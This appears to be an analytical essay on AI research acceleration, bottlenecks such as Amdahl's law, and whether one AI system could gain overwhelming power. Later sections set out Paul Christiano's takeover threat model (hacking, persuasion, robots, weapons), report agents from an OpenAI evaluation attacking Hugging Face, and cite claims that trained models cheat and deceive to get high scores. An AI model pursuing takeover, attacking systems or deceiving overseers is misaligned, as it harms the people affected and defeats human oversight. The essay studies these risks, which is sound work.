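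With only 92 pairs, small differences in score mean little. Guessing gets 46 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. The best model's 55 is therefore barely distinguishable from luck, and a score slightly below 46 doesn't show that a model has bad judgement. Agreeing with experts also doesn't guarantee being right. But the experts agree with one another far more often than chance would explain, and models that have improved enormously at mathematics have made no comparable improvement on this test.

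The two tests differ in what the model can learn as it goes. In *TasteVal*, it chooses an experiment, sees the result and chooses again, so a bad choice uses some computing power, but the model learns something from it. In *TASTE*, it has to predict from a written plan how years of research will turn out. Some of those outcomes may be unpredictable for anyone. Noahpinion quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that many real-world outcomes depend so much on chance that human experts already predict them nearly as well as possible, and doubt that AI will ever forecast elections much better than trained people do. In such fields, extra computing power would help more if it were used for experiments rather than for more thought.

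### Solutions without understanding

Many mathematicians object that a new result may be worth little if nobody learns anything from it. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a letter from 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they call solving problems a proxy for the real goal of conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sign of progress in understanding, because whoever solved it had almost certainly found an idea that others could study, simplify and eventually teach. Companies that use such problems as benchmarks can collect the solutions without studying, simplifying or teaching the ideas behind them.

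The medallists have a good case against the proofs as they stand. Tao complains in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* that a model may spend pages on something obvious and then compress the hardest step into a few sentences. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the written version of Alpöge's proof would be about 60,000 pages long, most of which he suspects is unnecessary.

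Several mathematicians have answered the letter. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, argues that mathematicians have always ranged from those who seek understanding in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand, and that neither attitude is wrong. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand. In the other response, Levent Doğan notes that universities spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they published, so they can hardly object when machines are good at producing papers.

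These replies defend the value of solutions, but the cases of Lichtman and Verhoeff answer the objection more directly, because in both a model produced a method that people could understand and use. The remaining objection is about how long it takes people to extract such ideas. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, accepts that AI proofs may contain important new ideas, but describes extracting them as slow, unpleasant work that earns little credit. A handful of experts could do this for one short proof, but OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on a single day, many of them over 100 pages long.

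AI systems don't have to wait for this work. A model can build on any lemma that Lean has accepted, whether or not a person understands it. Because Alpöge published his code, both Anthropic's models and other companies' models can build on it.

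## Would better problem-solving give an AI system more power than organisations that also use AI?

A proof is finished once a checker accepts it, but most plans have no effect until somebody carries them out. Suppose an AI system designs a cheaper battery for electric cars. The system may lack information that nobody has written down, such as how pure a supplier's lithium usually is. The battery also needs testing, which takes time however good the design is. If it has to survive 1,000 charge cycles and each takes four hours, a full test lasts about five and a half months, even if the laboratory tests hundreds of batteries side by side. Somebody has to pay for a factory, workers have to build it, and safety regulators have to approve the battery. The outcome also depends on how other companies respond, since a rival may cut its prices or car makers may stay with a supplier they know.

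Better thinking can shorten many of these steps. An accurate model of how batteries age could replace most of the tests, and a convincing business plan could bring in money sooner. The system might also find a plan that avoids the slow steps, such as licensing the design to a company that already has a factory, though that company would still have to agree.

Harmful plans often need fewer steps than useful ones. Someone who breaks into a bank's computers doesn't have to build a factory or apply for a licence. The time it takes to turn good ideas into useful products is therefore a poor guide to how quickly an AI system could do damage.

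### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up a program less than one might hope, because some of the program can't use them and takes as long as before. Engineers now write this as

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

where *p* is the share of the original time that gets faster and *s* is how many times faster it gets. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of a 100-day project a hundred times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, but the other 10 days remain, so the project takes 10.9 days. The whole project goes about nine times as fast, and even an infinitely fast AI could only make it ten times as fast.

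| Share of the work AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | No limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Speeding up 99 per cent of the work tenfold has the same effect as speeding up 90 per cent a hundredfold. An AI system that handles nearly every step at a moderate pace can therefore be as useful as a much faster one that leaves a tenth of the work to people.

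The law also shrinks the 167-year lead in Arbital's example of a project two months ahead of its rival. If a tenth of the project consists of waiting for experiments and deliveries, thinking a thousand times as fast makes the whole project only 9.9 times as fast. Two months then bring about 20 months of ordinary progress, which most companies would still value highly.

### More activity than output

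Naam's figures for OpenAI, 124 times as many tokens per researcher but only 1.6 times as many experiments, are a less extreme case of Amdahl's law than they look. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* describes the 124-fold rise as growth in the typical research employee's output since December. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher made only modest use of agents at the start of the year, so the multiple starts from a low base. Agents' working time has also grown much less than their token output. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports an 11-fold rise, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per researcher per day.

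A 1.6-fold rise in experiments is consistent with agents eliminating about 38 per cent of the work on each experiment and leaving the rest unchanged. OpenAI's computing power also grew over the period, so agents may not have caused the whole increase.

OpenAI's other data show where agents still need people. High-level planning accounts for a minimal share of what agents write. Over the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Naam adds in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that agents completed only 86 per cent of tasks under 15 minutes without help. He contrasts this with METR's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which could complete three-hour coding tasks with 80 per cent reliability. The tasks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that benchmarks overstate how much of a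 real job AI can do alone.

At Anthropic, too, activity has risen faster than progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models only about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a blog post by an OpenAI employee, mentions the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' abilities. If extra chips account for part of the doubling, the extra code had an even smaller effect.

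*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 software developers, provides the best evidence from outside AI companies. It tracked developers before and after they began using AI tools and compared them with similar developers who hadn't. Developers saved 40 per cent more changes to their code when they used tools that complete lines of code. The cumulative gain was 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous ones. But MIT Sloan reports that developers worked on only 50 per cent more projects and made only 30 per cent more releases. For the newest tools, Quartz (2026) reports 741 per cent more lines of code but only 20 per cent more releases.

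Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. To see what that means, suppose AI and people contribute equally at first, and set the effort of each to 1. The standard formula is then

output = (½ × AI effort⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the power of −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Raising AI effort by 180 per cent, to 2.8, raises output by 24 per cent. Raising it without limit raises output by only 26 per cent. The equal starting shares are an assumption, but they give a result close to the measured rise in releases.

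Even the extra releases may not have done much for users. On four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use. People have limited time for apps, and better programming tools don't give them more.

### Could the gap close?

Amdahl's law and the elasticity both describe a fixed division of work between AI and people, but that division is changing quickly. In an update to its September report, OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Some of the increase may reflect changes in which tasks people gave to agents. Progress is also uneven, with agents succeeding 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that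 serves models to users.

If progress continues, the largest gains could come late. Automating the first half of a project can at most double its speed, while raising the automated share from 90 to 99 per cent increases the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times. A company could therefore see modest benefits for years and then a sudden jump as AI takes over the last few steps, so small gains in output today are weak evidence against large ones later.

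In some fields, the gap between solving a problem and using the solution is already small. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that people and AI systems reported software vulnerabilities at a much higher rate in 2026 than in 2025. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain. The result is still plausible, because an agent can look for a flaw and test it on the same computer, without waiting for a laboratory or a regulator. An attacker can then exploit the flaw before developers fix it.

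AI research falls in between, because it happens on computers but needs many of them. Forethought's model suggests that automated AI research could produce far more advanced systems within months, even with a fixed supply of chips. But most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main limit.

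Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to test whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of chips. Their basic model implied that it can, but a version that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments implied that labour and chips have to grow together. The two models give opposite forecasts for a laboratory with millions of AI researchers and a fixed number of chips, and four companies provide too little data to choose between them.

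### Billions of fast agents

In the 2026 Hinton Lectures, a public series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, Paul Christiano made one of the most detailed cases that AI systems could soon overcome these obstacles. He is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and previously led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, but he was speaking for himself. He expects AI to speed up AI research within a year or two, much as it has already sped up mathematics. He thinks this could soon lead to billions of agents that are better than the best people at almost everything and think much faster.

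He expects such agents to have advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. Together, these advantages would deal with most of the steps that delay a plan. Hacking can provide information, money and computing power without anyone's permission. Persuasion can win permission, or get people to do physical work the agents can't do themselves. Robots can do that work, and weapons can deter people from interfering.

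Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals while people who want to stop them are as helpless as an individual trying to stop the US military. He sees a high risk of this within three years. If developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, he puts the chance of a takeover at about 50%. He acknowledges that no quantitative model or set of past cases supports any particular number.

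The evidence for the four advantages is uneven. The case for hacking is strongest, since AI is already finding security flaws much faster than before. The case for robots is weakest, because a plan that depends on a million robots can't proceed until somebody manufactures them. The number of agents may matter less than their quality, if Naam is right that each added agent contributes less to hard problems. But the agents Christiano describes would also be better than today's, so evidence about adding copies of current models doesn't refute him.

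In Christiano's view, the attack on Hugging Face by agents from an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome or aim for complete control. In response, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. People could therefore still stop these systems, at least when the company running the computers wanted to.

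A later restriction had less effect on OpenAI's overall work. In August, the company found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and allowed it to run only in more secure environments. The computing power used for training and testing Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in a week, but researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. Restricting one model slows AI development much less than restricting the chips would.

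### Slow institutions and many rivals

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They differ from Christiano mainly about what will set the pace of that transformation. They think people and organisations will change more slowly than AI's abilities, and that this slower change will determine when most of the effects arrive.

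Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but each drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. If a drug takes ten years to reach patients, one for finding the molecule and nine for testing and approval, an AI that finds the molecule in a day saves only one year. They don't treat this delay as permanent, and want researchers to ask how much of the testing a computer could simulate and how regulators could work faster. Cutting testing and approval from nine years to five would save four times as much time as finding the molecule in a day.

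Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with a clear test of success and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. An earlier essay by two of them, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argues that AI use in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention.

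This argument is strong when applied to the spread of useful AI through hospitals, courts and government offices, which can refuse it or delay adopting it, but weaker when applied to a system that ignores refusals. The rules that keep an untested drug out of hospitals don't stop someone from releasing a computer virus. Slow institutions may even increase the danger from such a system, because they would also be slow to adopt AI for their own protection.

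Another reason Kapoor and colleagues doubt that one system would end up with overwhelming power is that they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Society could then rely on many defences, from better computer security to stronger institutions, instead of depending on a few developers to keep their models safe and out of the wrong hands. They consider this resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

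An essay published by RAND, an American research institute, goes further and argues that a superintelligence already exists, spread across millions of models, agents and applications. On this account, much of AI's power comes from the ordinary advantages of machines, which are fast, have extraordinary memories, and cost little to copy and run. As more systems interact, they can collectively do things no single model can.

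RAND's account is useful because many studies of AI risk consider only the newest model from a leading company. But calling the whole collection a superintelligence blurs the distinction between a single integrated system and millions of agents with different owners and goals, many of them working against each other. The world economy can also do things that none of its members can, but nobody can direct all of it at one target. RAND still considers the collection dangerous, partly because rules for a handful of leading companies don't cover it.

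### Organisations with the same AI

When models are widely available, an AI system that easily outperforms a company staffed only by people may have little advantage over a company that uses the same model. The company also has money, legal authority, buildings and people who trust it, which an AI system acting alone would have to get from others. Analogies with past corporations leave out this access to AI, because those corporations had no comparable systems to use.

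Suppose a bank's software has 100 serious flaws, and an AI model can find 90 of them. If the bank doesn't use AI, an attacker with the model has 90 flaws to exploit. If the bank runs the same model first and fixes what it finds, the attacker may have almost none, because copies of a model tend to notice the same things. That similarity makes copies poor at checking one another's work, but here it helps the defender. But the bank has to fix the flaws in time, which may be harder than finding them.

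Now suppose the attacker has a slightly better model that finds 95 flaws, including the 90 the bank has fixed. That leaves five unfixed flaws, and the attacker needs only one. A small advantage can be decisive when success depends on a single weakness. It usually matters less in an ordinary market. A supermarket with slightly better forecasts than its rivals may waste less food and earn more, but they stay in business.

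The balance between attackers and defenders also differs between fields. A bank can repair its own software in a day, while a country protecting itself against a new disease has to make and distribute vaccines. The same model could be equally good at working out how to cause an outbreak and how to stop one, but stopping it takes far more physical work and cooperation. Organisations that use AI are a better check on attackers in fields where they can respond as quickly as an attacker can act.

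### When could one system pull ahead?

A developer could have a much better model than anyone else. Companies already have stronger models than the ones they sell. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* discusses data in which OpenAI's next internal model predicts text better than GPT-6.2, its newest public model. If AI speeds up AI research, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in ability. If everyone's progress doubled in speed, a rival three months behind would be behind by what used to be six months of progress. The lead would grow further if only the leader's progress accelerated.

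An AI system's lead in problem-solving would probably be largest in fields like mathematics and programming. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that an AI system can write practice problems in these fields, check the answers and train on the good ones. It can do this in private and at enormous scale. To get better at negotiating or running a factory, it may need data from real negotiations and factories, which is harder to collect in secret. Hacking is much more like programming than like running a factory, so the lead could also be large there, which would be bad for defenders.

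Control of most of the world's computing power is another possible route. Suppose one developer has 90 per cent of the chips, its rivals have the rest, and all of them use the same model. The developer can then run nine times as many agents as all its rivals together. But it would make progress only about three to five times as fast if the parallelisation exponent is between 0.5 and 0.7, as Ord estimates.

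The larger benefit would come from using the chips to develop better models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, not to training its final models or serving users. A developer with most of the chips could run most of the experiments. The disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two models matters less here because AI systems that do research also need chips, so a rival that is short of chips can't make up for it by running more of these systems.

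Control of most AI computing power would be expensive to keep. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. If a developer with 60 per cent of that power stopped buying chips, its share would fall to 30 per cent in ten months. To keep its majority, it would have to keep buying more than half of all new chips, and its suppliers, its rivals and several governments would see it doing so.

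An AI system could also outperform organisations with equally good models because the people in them work too slowly. By mid-October, according to iXBT, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10 per cent ran at least 16. If each of 16 agents needs four minutes of a person's attention every hour, that person has 64 minutes of work per hour and falls steadily further behind. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users feel mentally exhausted from supervising several fast agents.

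In a conflict, the time people take to approve an AI's actions could decide the outcome. If an attack takes five minutes and a bank needs 20 to approve a response, having the same model as the attacker won't help the bank respond in time. The bank can let its AI act without approval, as it may already let software block suspicious card payments. But staff then lose the chance to catch the AI's mistakes, such as shutting every customer out of their account because of a false alarm. Competing firms face similar pressure to skip approval even without an attack, since a firm that checks every decision may lose business to one that doesn't.

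Organisations that hand over such decisions also depend on their AI to act in their interests. If one copy of a model guards a bank and another attacks it, the two would normally oppose each other, because each follows its own instructions. But Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and deceive people to get them. Both copies would have any such tendency. The bank could choose a guard from a different developer, but it can't know in advance which model will attack it. Models from different developers may also have similar faults if their training methods are similar.
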